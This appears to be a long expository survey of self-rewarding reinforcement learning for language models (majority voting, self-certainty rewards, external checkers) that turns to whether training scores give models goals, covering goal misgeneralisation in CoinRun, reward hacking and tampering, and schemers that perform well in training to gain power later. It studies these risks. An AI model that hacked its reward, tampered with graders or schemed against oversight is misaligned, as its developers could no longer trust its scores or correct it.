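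The researchers also tried training with self-certainty as a warm-up, then with tests for 40 steps. The model reached 15.1% when they switched after 50 steps, about the same as with tests from the start, but only 12.0% when they switched after 105 steps. A short warm-up could therefore save some of the work of writing tests, but it did not produce a better model.

Jin and colleagues did not test majority voting, because it is hard to decide when two programs count as the same answer. One patch for `nthroot_mod` might return 0 at the top of the function whenever `a` is a multiple of `p`, while another might widen a search loop to include 0. The two patches behave alike, but their text differs. Running both on the same inputs would settle most such cases, but part of the judgement would then come from the Python interpreter.

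### Wrong votes that cancel

Other evidence suggests that majority voting should work better than the sharpening argument implies. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) analyses the whole batch instead of the single question. A training step adds up the weight changes from every question in the batch and applies them together. At batch sizes of 64 to 128, a question's own responses accounted for less than 1% of the change in what the model wrote for that question, and the other questions accounted for nearly all of it.

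A wrong vote therefore does harm mainly if it pushes the weights in the same direction as other wrong votes. One wrong majority might come from a slip in algebra and another from a misread condition, and the changes that would encourage these mistakes may have little in common. If B changes of length 1 have an average pairwise cosine ρ, their sum has length

√(B × (1 + (B − 1) × ρ)).

The cosine is 1 for two changes in the same direction, 0 for changes at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The length of the sum grows with the square root of B when ρ is zero, but eventually grows in proportion to B when ρ is positive.

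In one model, Wilson and colleagues measured a ρ of about 0.022 for the changes that correct labels produce on questions with a right majority. For the errors that voting introduces, ρ was at most about 0.0004, no more than a random reward would give. In a batch of 256 questions where each correct-label change has length 1 and ρ is 0.022, the sum of the changes has a length of about 41. If the vote is wrong on 77 questions and each wrong vote adds an unrelated error of length 1, the sum of the errors has a length of only about 8.8. If that sum is at right angles to the correct update, it turns the update by about 12 degrees. In a batch of 10,000 questions with the same share of wrong votes, the turn is about 2 degrees. But if the errors were as closely aligned with each other as the correct changes are, the update would remain about 17 degrees off however large the batch became.

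Wilson and colleagues checked this on five models with between 1.7 and 8 billion weights. Two updates computed from correct labels differ if they come from different questions, so the researchers first measured the cosine between such updates, which ranged from 0.37 to 0.84. The cosine between majority-vote updates and correct-label updates was about the same. After correcting for the noise from sampling questions, the researchers estimated the cosine between the two kinds of update at between 0.997 and 1.013. (Sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1.) On average, both rewards moved the weights in the same direction.

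They also deliberately flipped correct labels. In some tests they chose the labels at random. In others they flipped the same proportion by a rule, marking the longest correct responses as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right. The table gives results for one of the five models.

| Reward | Responses marked wrongly | Cosine with the correct-label update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
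| Labels flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Labels flipped by length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Labels flipped by length | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| Average self-certainty | not applicable | 0.90 |
| Response length | not applicable | −0.42 |

Random flips do so little harm for a simple reason. If each label flips with probability ε, the expected reward for a response with true reward r is

(1 − ε) × r + ε × (1 − r) = ε + (1 − 2ε) × r.

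The constant ε has no effect on the average update, just as adding 10 to both rewards had none in the two-action example. The average update is therefore the correct one multiplied by 1 − 2ε. With 30% of labels flipped, the model still moves in the right direction, at 40% of the speed. The length rule fails because it encourages short responses on every question. Self-certainty likewise favours confident responses on every question.

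Finally, the researchers trained a model with 4 billion weights for 20 steps on each reward. To test it, they took the most common of 64 answers to each of 500 maths problems. Accuracy rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with voting and to 84.5% with correct labels. The original model had a wrong majority on 66 of the hardest problems. After training on votes, the majority was right on 13 of these, about three times as many as fresh samples alone would produce. None of the 66 was a training question, so the improvement had to come from what the model learned on other questions, rather than from sharpening each question separately.

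### How this fits with collapse

The two sets of results mostly describe different stages of training. Wilson and colleagues looked at checkpoints up to step 20, whereas the collapses came after hundreds of steps. A reward can favour better answers early in training and stop doing so as the model changes.

Their measurements already show signs of this. They found that voting errors at different steps were only slightly related, but over nine steps the errors added up slightly faster than in a random walk. Even a small error shared across steps could matter after a thousand steps. The run trained on correct labels also ended ahead, and doubling the batch size for voting did not close the gap, so something other than errors within a single batch was limiting voting.

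Answering 0 to everything is the extreme case of a shared error. Early in training, the wrong votes in a varied batch are scattered across answers such as 7, "no solution" and 42, so a larger batch helps cancel them out. If the model drifts towards a few stock answers, the wrong votes begin to push it in the same direction, and a larger batch no longer cancels them. Wilson and colleagues did not track a training run through such a change, so this explanation fits their results but remains untested.

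The single-problem runs by He and colleagues are also consistent with this. With one problem, no other questions can cancel or outvote a mistake, and in 22 of 25 runs training only reinforced the original answer. But six other single-problem runs, on problems where the best-rewarded response was mostly wrong, corrected the model's answers to two unseen problems, so here too training on a mistake taught the model something that helped elsewhere.

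The runs on small sets of problems are harder to reconcile. Wilson and colleagues expect trouble when a model returns to the same questions until its errors accumulate. But in He and colleagues' runs on 32 problems, the model trained on each problem about 600 times without collapsing. Their explanation is that the model memorised a few answers and otherwise changed little. That may be right, but it means repetition alone is not enough to cause collapse.

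### More selective confidence rewards

A more demanding comparison might help if confidence misleads because one average hides too much. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) first shows that plain self-certainty can fail badly. In one run, average self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5 between steps 30 and 80, while accuracy on a set of maths problems fell from 73.4% to zero.

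Selective Internal Feedback (SIF) sorts the tokens of each response from most to least certain and takes the average certainty in ten windows spread along the ranking. One response beats another if it has the higher average in at least eight of the ten windows, so a few extremely confident passages are not enough to beat another response. A response gets a reward of 1 if it beats at least three quarters of the others, and 0 if not. The program ignores responses shorter than 550 tokens, which it treats as too short to fill the windows, and skips any question for which all the remaining responses get the same reward.

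The table gives average accuracy on 12 maths and science tests. The SIF figures come from the end of training, while those for plain self-certainty and for correct answers come from whichever checkpoint did best on separate validation problems.

| Model | Before training | Self-certainty | SIF | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 24.7% | 24.9% | 26.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B | 24.0% | 34.5% | 39.2% | 36.1% |
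| Qwen3, 1.7B | 39.2% | 43.5% | 45.3% | 43.8% |

Surprisingly, SIF did better than training on correct answers for two of the three models. One possible reason is that a model learns nothing from a correct-answer reward when all its responses to a question are right or all are wrong, whereas SIF can still rank them. The results cover only small models and one training set-up, so they are too limited to show that confidence is a better guide than truth.

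The details of the comparison seem to matter. When Lu and colleagues gave a reward of 1 to the two most self-certain responses in each group, accuracy eventually fell to 6.1%. Discarding responses at random did not prevent collapse either. With SIF, the accuracy of the model's training responses still fell by about 4 points between the middle and the end of one run, compared with 44 points with plain self-certainty. The runs do not show whether SIF would prevent collapse in much longer training.

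Zhang and colleagues' method, CoVo, addresses the trick of answering 0. At each stage of the reasoning, it checks to which of the group's final answers the model assigns the highest probability, and it gives a higher reward when the reasoning points steadily towards the model's eventual answer. In the sucrose example, working that leads to 68.4 grams would count against a final answer of 0, provided that another attempt had ended in 68.4. If every attempt ends in 0, CoVo has no other answer to compare it with. On a standard set of maths problems, a small Llama model scored 51.2% when trained with CoVo, compared with 51.8% when trained on correct answers.

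### Checks outside the model

A model that marks its own work can do better than a vote when marking is easy. He et al. tested this on the Countdown number puzzle. The model wrote a solution, then a second prompt asked it whether the solution was correct, and its answer set the reward. This worked much better than an entropy reward. Around step 200 the model began to produce wrong solutions that it marked as right, but the accuracy of its marking later recovered. The quality of the marking depended on the model and the prompt. The instruction-tuned version rose from above 60% to above 80% with either of two marking prompts, while the base version learned with only one of them.

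Because arithmetic determines whether a Countdown solution is correct, He and colleagues group self-marking with external rewards. But the model still produces the verdict and can get it wrong. A short program that evaluates the expression would mark the same solutions without error. For other tasks, a program can test a proposed integral numerically at many points, the Python interpreter can run code, and Lean can check formal proofs. With such checks, people don't need to write an answer for every new problem, because the same procedure can judge any number of attempts.

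These checks can give the training program information that the model's responses do not contain. If all ten attempts at the SymPy question end in "no solution", a vote rewards them all equally, so GRPO does not change the model. A program that tries all 17 remainders finds x = 0 and marks every attempt wrong. GRPO would still not change the model, since the rewards are all 0, but the error would be visible, and training would encourage, rather than discourage, any later attempt that found the solution.

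He and colleagues argue that such checkers remain equally reliable however good the model becomes. That is true of the interpreter and Lean, which apply their rules in the same way to every input, but not of the tests or formal statements that people give them to check, because a more capable model may find more of the gaps in these. An outside check ties the reward to something other than the model's opinion, but only for the part of the task it covers.

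### Whose judgement is it?

Shafayat and colleagues describe their method as self-training in which "the model's own judgment" supplies the reward. In majority voting, the model attempts a question several times without seeing its other attempts, and nobody asks it which answer is right. The training program extracts the answers, counts them and rewards the most common one. People wrote that rule because agreement often goes along with correctness. A rule that rewarded the least common answer would have used the same attempts to train the model in the opposite direction.

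A vote is thus closer to a measurement of the model than to a judgement by it. The same is true of self-certainty, which another program calculates from the model's probabilities. Such a measurement can differ widely from anything one might call the model's opinion. In the sucrose case, the model's written reasoning supported 68.4 grams, but the reward went to the answer 0.

Self-marking can more reasonably be called self-evaluation, because the model reads a response and produces a verdict on it. People still write the marking prompt and decide how a verdict changes the weights. Yang and colleagues note in their survey that many self-rewarding methods also start from a model trained on human examples and use requests written by people. They classify methods by which parts of training need continuing human input, and add that even a reward with no human in the loop can depend on rules, tools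 and tests that people designed.

The fact that people wrote the rule does not settle whether the evaluation is the model's own. Batali and Grundy argue that every learner needs at least one evaluator it did not learn. An animal's pain is still its own, although natural selection shaped it. A clearer difference is that an animal keeps its evaluator, whereas the program that counts votes stays with the developer when the model leaves training. The model may have become more consistent or more accurate without any new ability to tell whether an answer is right. A model trained to mark its own work does keep whatever marking skill it has gained, and can use it on later tasks if someone asks for a verdict or if it has learned to check its work unprompted.

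## What a training score implies about a model's goals

A model's self-evaluations do not reveal what it aims at, if it aims at anything. Training a model to maximise a score does not by itself show that the model wants a high score, though people often infer this. For example, if developers trained a coding model on hidden tests, it would take a further argument to show that the model wants to pass them.

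### The missing step

Halberstadt noticed the gap while thinking about GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 learned by predicting how texts continue, and its score depended on how close each prediction was to the real continuation. Halberstadt wondered whether a superhuman version might hack the internet and make every article identical so that its predictions were always right, and at first thought it might, but on reflection this seemed unlikely.

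A superhuman GPT-3 would know how to carry out such an attack, since it would have to continue essays about one. But it would have a reason to do so only if training had also made it look for ways to reduce its prediction error. Training has no obvious way to produce that tendency, because a clumsy attack would not improve any predictions and so would give gradient descent no partial success to build on. GPT-3's developers also collected the training texts beforehand, so nothing the model wrote in training could have changed them.

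Halberstadt allows that such a model might still have goals that merely correlated with good scores in the past. Halberstadt therefore thinks that even a score that perfectly captured what humanity wants would probably not produce a system with that goal.

### The comparison with evolution

Halberstadt's main evidence comes from evolution. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, yet people have sex with contraception. They act on appetites and feelings that helped their ancestors reproduce, usually without aiming at reproduction. Halberstadt therefore calls people "adaptation executers" rather than "fitness maximizers", terms associated with the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky.

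Hubinger and colleagues suggest that selection might produce such substitutes because they require less calculation. A child who valued only its future descendants would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later, while a child who dislikes pain doesn't need to. The best rewards in Singh and colleagues' experiments differed from fitness for a related reason. Agents with short lives or poor models of their world did better when they learned from a signal other than fitness.

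The comparison between evolution and training has weaknesses, and Hubinger and colleagues do not expect it to withstand close scrutiny. Early humans had no way to find out about genes, so they would have needed an inborn idea of DNA to value spreading their own, whereas a language model has read a great deal about tests, rewards and training before anyone rewards it. Evolution also shapes a brain only indirectly, through DNA, while gradient descent adjusts the weights themselves. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use the analogy to argue that future AI systems will have alien preferences. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* makes the broader complaint that their case is closer to an extended metaphor than to a theory that data could refute.

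Humans are a counterexample to the rule that selecting for X always produces a desire for X, and one counterexample is enough to refute it. But the human case does not show how often the rule fails. It may have failed for humans partly because they did not know what they were being selected for, and language models are not ignorant of their training score in the same way.

### When training might produce an internal objective

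Hubinger and colleagues call the standard that training uses to choose among models the *base objective*. For the coding model, it is the expected score on the hidden tests. Programmers set the base objective, but they can't directly set an internal objective, and a model may not have one. If it does, and pursues it perfectly, the two are related as follows:

θ* = the weights θ that maximise E[O_base(π_θ)],

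π_θ = the policy π that maximises E[O_internal(π)] for a model with weights θ.

The internal objective affects the training score only through the policy it leads to.

Whether training produces an internal search at all may depend on how varied the tasks are. Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model, which measures optimisation in bits, each of which halves the number of remaining candidates. Training has P bits to spend on N situations that each need a different policy. It can spend f(x) of them on building a model that does x bits of searching for itself, and divide the rest among the situations. Each situation then gets

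(P − f(x)) / N + x.

To take an invented example, let P be 1,000 and f(x) be x². The best choice of x is then N/2.

| Situations (N) | Best amount of internal search (x) | Bits per situation without search | Bits per situation with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 500 | 500.5 |
| 20 | 10 | 50 | 55 |
| 60 | 30 | 16.7 | 31.7 |

Internal search makes almost no difference when there are two situations, and training can tune a habit for each. With 60 situations, it nearly doubles the total, because the model can apply all of its own search to whichever situation it is in.

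Hubinger and colleagues also expect pressure towards compact policies to favour internal search, since a general method for solving mazes takes less space to describe than every turn of one very long maze. A need to predict people, who pursue goals themselves, should favour it too, as should a large network and a memory for intermediate results. Internal search should be less useful when the task is narrow, computing time is limited or designers supply a search procedure. Gradient descent must also be able to reach internal search in small steps, which is difficult if half a search procedure is no better than none.

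Current coding models meet several of the conditions thought to favour internal objectives. They work on varied tasks, have learned from human writing, and can reread their own reasoning. This makes internal objectives more plausible in these models, though it has not been established that these conditions cause them.

Even when the training data point to the right objective, a model may learn a different one. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a button that always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, in a world with no other way to light it. The reward comes when the lamp lights, which shows that the objective is to light the lamp. But a model whose goal is to press the button as often as possible behaves the same way as one whose goal is to light the lamp, so it earns the same reward.

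### The coin at the end of the level

The CoinRun result that Ringer uses comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). In training, the agent had to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin beside the end wall, and it earned a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. When the coin was in random places, the agent still moved right through the levels skilfully but generally ignored the coin.

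The number of coins collected can hide this, because the coin is often along the agent's route. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels and 50,000 test levels. The trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, and a simple program that only ran and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues, whose paper promotes a proprietary training method, think the small difference plausibly came from the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

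An agent that headed for the end wall would have done as well on the training levels as one that simply went right, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable to see which the agent had learned. It ran straight through the wall all 114 times it got there. The critic's estimates, however, were highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, and across 950 images the presence of a coin made no significant difference to them. The actor and the critic had learned different substitutes for the coin from the same correct reward.

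The training rewards did not indicate whether the designers wanted the agent to reach the coin or the right-hand end of the level. The agent went wrong much less often when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, which provided that information. Shah and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that scattering the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

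The experiment does not show that the agent had "go right" as an internal objective. A network that compared routes by how far right they led would behave this way, but so would one that had learned to press "right" and to jump at obstacles. Langosco and colleagues call behaviour goal-directed if the pursuit of some reward explains an agent's path better than a fixed set of responses does. They state that their work does not demonstrate learned optimisation.

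Language models can make the same kind of mistake. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), the correct answer to every training question was A, and models learned to choose A instead of the right answer. Their choices no longer matched their written reasoning. More generally, Bellot, Richens and Everitt conclude in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) that observed behaviour can narrow down what an AI system believes or will do in new conditions, but can't uniquely determine it.

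### Reward as a cause rather than a target

In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that trained agents generally do not optimise for reward. Like Ringer, he starts from how reward changes the weights. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, and these are mostly about rubbish and bins.

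The robot may later discover that the button causes the reward. It could then press the button itself, but its choices still come from computations about rubbish. Pressing the button would also train it to press buttons instead of tidying. A robot that understood this would have a reason not to press it.

Turner calls an agent a *reward optimiser* if it reliably prefers reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. He argues that selecting for high reward need not produce such agents, because training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward, as in CoinRun. He also doesn't accept theorems showing that an algorithm converges on the policy with the most reward as evidence that it must. Those theorems assume the agent tries every action, and a real-world agent that did so would soon destroy itself. Training can't reinforce an action the agent never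 tries, just as a person who never tries cocaine doesn't become addicted, however rewarding it would have been.

He restricted the argument to *model-free* policy gradients, which adjust the policy directly instead of planning with a separate model of the world. This includes the usual methods for training language models. In a later essay he separates three claims:

- Reward is not, by definition, what a trained system optimises for.
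- Reward functions do not represent goals in realistic settings.
- Systems trained by reinforcement learning will not primarily try to optimise the reward signal.

The first two claims are about what reward is. The third is a prediction, and Turner has withdrawn one of his arguments for it. He had argued that an agent would know nothing about reward early in training, so it would already have other motives by the time training could strengthen thoughts about reward. But a language model has learned about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins. If it thinks about reward while working on a task and then does well, training can strengthen that way of thinking. Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, but he still predicts that it will not arise spontaneously.

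Turner does not count most reward hacking as evidence against his view. If the SymPy model made its patch work only for the numbers it expected in the tests, it would be exploiting a gap in the task. If it tried to overwrite the number that the test program sends to the learner, it would instead be acting on the reward itself. Turner points to an Anthropic experiment designed to lead a model gradually towards changing its own reward function. The model did so in far less than 1% of trials.

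To count against his prediction, a published result would have to meet three conditions. The system must choose more reward over completing the task more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks. This tendency must come from ordinary reinforcement learning, not from instructions or examples that tell the model to maximise reward. The system must also try to influence the reward signal itself, for example by tampering with the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

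Because of the last condition, Turner's test would miss a model whose overriding goal was reward but which pursued it only by passing tests, perhaps because it had never found a way to tamper. The model's written reasoning would not reliably reveal that goal either, because, as Turner notes, a model that mentions "reward" may just mean doing well.

### Agents that plan

Critics reply that the restriction to model-free methods leaves out the systems that matter most. An agent that predicts the results of its actions and picks the one it expects to bring the most future reward is pursuing reward by design, and will do so more effectively as its predictions improve. Some of these critics think people also pursue reward, but badly. A person might refuse to enter a machine that offered endless pleasant experiences because the thought of abandoning their family is so vivid that it outweighs everything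 else. Others answer that intelligent, rational people often have aims that conflict with their own pleasure, and don't give up those aims as they get better at planning.

Turner agrees that AIXI, a theoretical agent defined as a reward maximiser, would optimise for reward. He does not expect the same from a search procedure that uses a trained network to evaluate positions. Such a planner pursues whatever its value function rates highly, which may not be what brings reward. For example, a planner that maximised the CoinRun critic's estimates would have gone to the wall and stayed there, even if the coin was somewhere else.

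Language models have features of both model-free and model-based systems. The algorithms that train them are mostly model-free, but the models have learned a lot about how the world works and can write out a plan before they act. A model that predicts a grader will score its code patch is able to plan for a high score, whether or not training has given it that aim.

### Different motives with the same score

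Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, developed the *behavioural selection model* to compare such possibilities. It treats a model's behaviour as the result of many internal computations, which gain or lose influence during training depending on the actions they lead to. In this framework, a *motive* is a computation that favours actions it predicts will bring about some result. The term is used to predict behaviour and does not imply a separate mechanism in the network.

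For a coding model, part of the causal graph looks like this:

actions → tests passed and reward-model score → reward → influence after training → long-term results

To predict how a motive will fare in training, one asks which actions it would favour and whether those actions would increase its influence afterwards. Suppose a SymPy patch earns one point for each of three hidden tests it passes, plus up to one point from a reward model that rates the explanation. In one version of the task, all the tests are sound. In another, one test passes only if the output is wrong, and the model can guess this because an older test in the project contains the same mistake. If the model is equally skilled whatever its motive, the scores are as follows.

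| Motive | Score with sound tests | Score with one wrong test |
|---|---|---|
| Make the function correct and explain it well | 4 | 3 |
| Pass tests and please the reward model | 4 | 4 |
| Get as much reward as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Gain power after release, for some long-term purpose | 4 | 4 |

The last motive does well because the model must score highly to have any influence after training. If the tests are sound, all four motives score equally well. If a test is wrong, only the motive the developers intended is at a disadvantage. The developers can reduce that disadvantage by correcting the test or by changing the instructions to match what the grader rewards.

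Training can also strengthen a motive that only happens to lead to rewarded behavior. Suppose a model's motive is to raise the number in the log file where the training program records rewards. If the model can raise that number only by passing tests, training strengthens the motive. If it can edit the log without changing the reward used in training, doing so does not strengthen the motive.

Motives that earn the same score in training can lead to different behaviour afterwards. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* uses the term *fitness-seeking* for motives aimed at reward, at influence after training, or at something close to these. It proposes an "honest test" in which developers credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful. A model that wants reward now would accept, even if it expected that the developers would then not release it, while a model that wants influence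 after release would refuse. Developers who keep discarding models that fail the test might therefore end up with one whose bad motives are harder to notice. Researchers have begun to measure reward-seeking directly, as in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026).

The framework is weakest where a model's aims change for reasons other than reward. A model might revise its aims by reflecting on them, or copies of a model might influence one another through a shared memory. The order of training can matter too. If a model fails at a trick early and stops trying it, training may never reward a subtler version that would have worked.

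### What else decides between motives

When several motives earn the same score, which one the network ends up with depends on how likely it was to have each in the first place and how easily training can build each one. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to Bayesian reasoning, in which evidence updates a prior probability. If an intention to write correct code starts out 20 times as likely as reward-seeking, and training favours reward-seeking by a factor of 5, the first motive is still 4 times as likely as the second. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

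Training on human text is an important source of such priors. A language model begins reinforcement learning with many habits of helpful people, and it has little opportunity during training to discover every flaw in a grader. Some current models probably finish training without ever trying tricks that would have raised their scores.

Simplicity may favour a single aim that works on every task, since it could need fewer weights than a separate habit for each kind of task, and training can strengthen it on all of them. Habits have the advantage of speed, because a model that adds a check for zero whenever a complaint mentions remainders doesn't need to work out how the check will help it gain power.

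Redwood Research adds a reason to expect training to produce a model that seeks reward rather than one with long-term aims. A model with a long-term aim has to reason that it should score well only while this serves its aim. If scoring well always serves that aim during training, this reasoning never changes the model's behaviour, and training may remove it, leaving a model that just seeks good scores. This would happen only if gradient descent tends to remove computations that do not harm the score, which is uncertain. None of these considerations is enough to settle the question alone.

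### Counting possible goals

Another argument is based on the number of possible goals. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines the possibility of a *schemer*, a model that performs well in training as a way to get power later. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, such as making paperclips or spreading a religion, because power would help with all of them. A model that does well in training without scheming needs a more specific goal. There are therefore "more" possible schemers, so training should be expected to produce one, other things being equal.

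Carlsmith also gives a vaguer version of the argument, which he finds more persuasive. There seem to be many ways a model could become a schemer and still score well, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is some reason training would avoid it. He thinks much of the case for expecting schemers rests on some form of this argument. He is less persuaded by the related claim that schemers' goals could be simpler, because the gain in simplicity seems small.

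*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) replies with a parody of the counting argument. Researchers trained a network on 992 problems in four-digit addition. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so 19,999^99,999,008 functions answer all 992 problems correctly, and almost all of them give wrong answers to nearly everything else. The trained network could add new numbers, although counting the functions would predict that it could not.

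Bad solutions are also within reach. In another experiment, researchers deliberately produced networks that did almost perfectly on their training data but little better than chance on new data. These networks' weights were often close to those that ordinary training finds, yet ordinary training reached 98.5% accuracy on the new data. So gradient descent does not pick at random from all the functions that fit the training data.

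The result of a count also depends on what one counts. *counting arguments in ai safety* illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which asks for the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of the equilateral triangle inside it. The answer is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two ends at random, 1/2 if one picks its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint at random from the whole disc. A "random goal", like a "random chord", has no definite meaning until someone specifies how to choose it.

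Defenders of the argument point out that overfitting, in which a network memorises its training data instead of learning a general rule, was a real problem that researchers worked hard to solve. Researchers do not yet have comparable experience with scheming. The parody also tests whether a network generalises, which is different from whether it learns the intended rule. The addition network extended the intended rule to new sums, but the CoinRun agent coped well with new levels and still ignored the coin once it moved. Networks tend to learn patterns that generalise, but when several patterns fit the training data, they may not learn the intended one.

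More varied training corrected the CoinRun agent because going right no longer always led to a reward. It might not correct a schemer, which would try to score well on the new tasks too.

Belrose and Pope also object that the argument treats a goal as a separate part that training fills in at random. They think a model learns many habits, and that people later describe some patterns of its behaviour as goals. They add that even an explicit internal objective need not lead to coherent plans. Their example is a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. With more plans to choose from, it would find ones that fool the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room for ever and never operating, rather than start blackmailing the management. But that classifier is narrow and covers only past operations,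 so the example is weaker evidence about a model whose objective draws on a broad understanding of the world.

*Counting arguments in AI safety* still gives such arguments some weight, but less the further they are from how training works. For example, only a tiny share of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal as intelligent as a mouse might give it legs, yet evolution has produced legs many times. To estimate the chance that training produces a schemer, one would have to weight each possible goal by how easily gradient descent reaches it from a model that has already learned from human text. Neither the counting argument nor the success of networks at addition provides those weights.

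## Whether an outside standard can give a system goals of its own

Even if researchers knew exactly how the SymPy model chose its patches, they might still disagree about whether it had goals, because philosophers have competing accounts of what a goal is. These accounts differ mainly over whether an outside standard, such as a score on hidden tests, can become the system's own.

Accounts of goals often start from *norms*, meaning standards, moral or not, by which an activity can go well or badly. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, contrasts a glacier, which can't slide down a valley incorrectly, with a heart, which can pump badly. There is therefore a norm for what a heart does, but a heart doesn't pursue anything. An account of goals has to explain where norms come from and what a goal requires beyond a norm.

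### Functions from a history of selection

In the philosopher Ruth Millikan's theory, a thing has a *proper function* because selection favoured its ancestors for having a certain effect, whatever the thing can do now (summarised in Roloff, *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*). A heart too diseased to pump blood still has the function of pumping it. According to the encyclopedia entry *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, supporters of such theories usually allow the function to come from natural selection or some similar process.

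Learning is one such process, and the philosopher Fred Dretske made it essential to action. Butlin illustrates Dretske's theory with a bird whose visual system enters a particular state when red pellets are in view. The bird tries a pellet, likes it, and comes to peck whenever its visual system is in that state. Dretske requires that the internal state correlate with something in the environment, and that the system learn to respond to the state in a certain way partly because of that correlation. The bird meets these conditions, so its state represents red pellets and its pecking is an action. A thermostat doesn't qualify, because it learned nothing. Neither does the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer.

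Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that training a language model is also close enough to natural selection to produce functions. Training keeps arrangements of weights that reduce the loss, much as natural selection keeps traits that help an organism reproduce. Unlike mutations, gradient steps are not random, but they think this doesn't affect whether features have functions. That seems right, because the difference affects which networks training can reach, whereas a function requires only that a feature persisted because of its effects.

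Even that requirement is too weak on its own. Butlin mentions a leaking gas hose that stays broken because its fumes poison anyone who tries to repair it. Poisoning people explains why the leak lasts, but it is not the leak's function. Butlin follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea in accepting only certain processes as sources of functions, including natural selection and learning from feedback. Both can build complex systems that reliably bring about an outcome.

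### Butlin's argument about reinforcement learning

Butlin thinks that Dretske's conditions let in too much. AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012, learned to sort images into 1,000 categories from labelled examples. Some pattern of activity inside it goes along with pictures of pandas, and it learned to answer "panda" because of that match. It meets all three conditions, but it doesn't seem to pursue anything. Butlin's argument for treating reinforcement learning differently has four steps:

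1. In supervised learning, the feedback specifies the right output, and the next input doesn't depend on what the system just did. Whatever AlexNet calls one picture, the next picture is the same.
2. In reinforcement learning, the feedback is a reward and a new situation, which depends partly on the system's last action. An action that earns nothing may be the only way to reach a later reward.
3. To earn a high total over a whole episode, the system therefore has to learn to do some things for the sake of what they lead to. Butlin calls this sensitivity to *instrumental value*.
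4. When such learning has produced an output, one can explain the output by its contribution to reward over the episode. The explanation concerns the whole system's dealings with its environment, so it gives the whole system a goal and not merely a function to one of its parts.

On this view, a system that can no longer learn still has its goal, because its outputs result from the right kind of learning. A planning program with a ready-made model of its environment has no goal, because it didn't learn. A program that only learns which of several slot machines pays best also has no goal, because its choices don't change the situation it faces next.

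The SymPy model seems to qualify as having a goal if developers trained it on hidden tests. Searching for `nthroot_mod` earns no reward by itself, but it determines what the model reads next and makes a successful patch possible. GRPO gives one score to the whole attempt, so it doesn't calculate what each step leads to. But Butlin accepts a similarly crude method, Monte Carlo control, which averages the total reward that followed each action on past attempts. The model would therefore have a goal, and would keep it after release.

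The result partly depends on what counts as one output. Butlin treats a whole sentence as a single output of a translation program. If a whole patch also counted as one output, a model that wrote it in one go would be in the same position as the slot-machine program, and so would the policy that chose once between actions A and B. A model that searches, reads and edits in turn avoids this problem.

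### Models trained in both ways

Butlin denies that a language model trained only to predict text is an agent. During that training, its prediction of the next word has no effect on the text it receives next. When the model is in use, the words it produces become part of its input, but it never learned to exploit this.

Coding models now usually go through both imitation training and reinforcement learning. If the SymPy model adds a check for zero because it saw many such checks in human code, and reinforcement learning only made the habit slightly more common, then imitation explains most of what it wrote. But if the model learned from reward to reproduce a fault before editing anything, that step is an action in Butlin's sense. Butlin says that systems become agents gradually, as learning from reward explains more of their outputs. A coding model might therefore pursue a goal in some of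 what it does and imitate people in the rest. Researchers would have to compare its behaviour before and after reinforcement learning to tell which is which.

The case is harder when one model is trained to copy another. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) describes how the company DeepSeek used a strong model to generate about 800,000 chains of reasoning and then trained smaller models to imitate them. If a developer did this with the SymPy model's transcripts, the copy might run the same tests and write the same patches. Butlin holds that a network trained by supervision to mimic a reinforcement learner is not an agent, because its training was not sensitive to instrumental value. On this view, only the original would have a goal, even if nobody could tell the two apart by watching them work.

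Butlin accepts this kind of result for people too. He holds that a perfect replica of a human that formed by chance in a swamp would not immediately be an agent. In *The agency in language agents*, a later paper listed in the PhilPeople directory, he also argues that it isn't obvious that programs built around language models are agents, because they choose their outputs by querying a language model.

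### Which goal the history supplies

If training gives a system a goal, the training history also has to determine which goal. One could say that the CoinRun agent's goal was to get the coin and that it failed whenever it ran past one, or that training selected it for going right.

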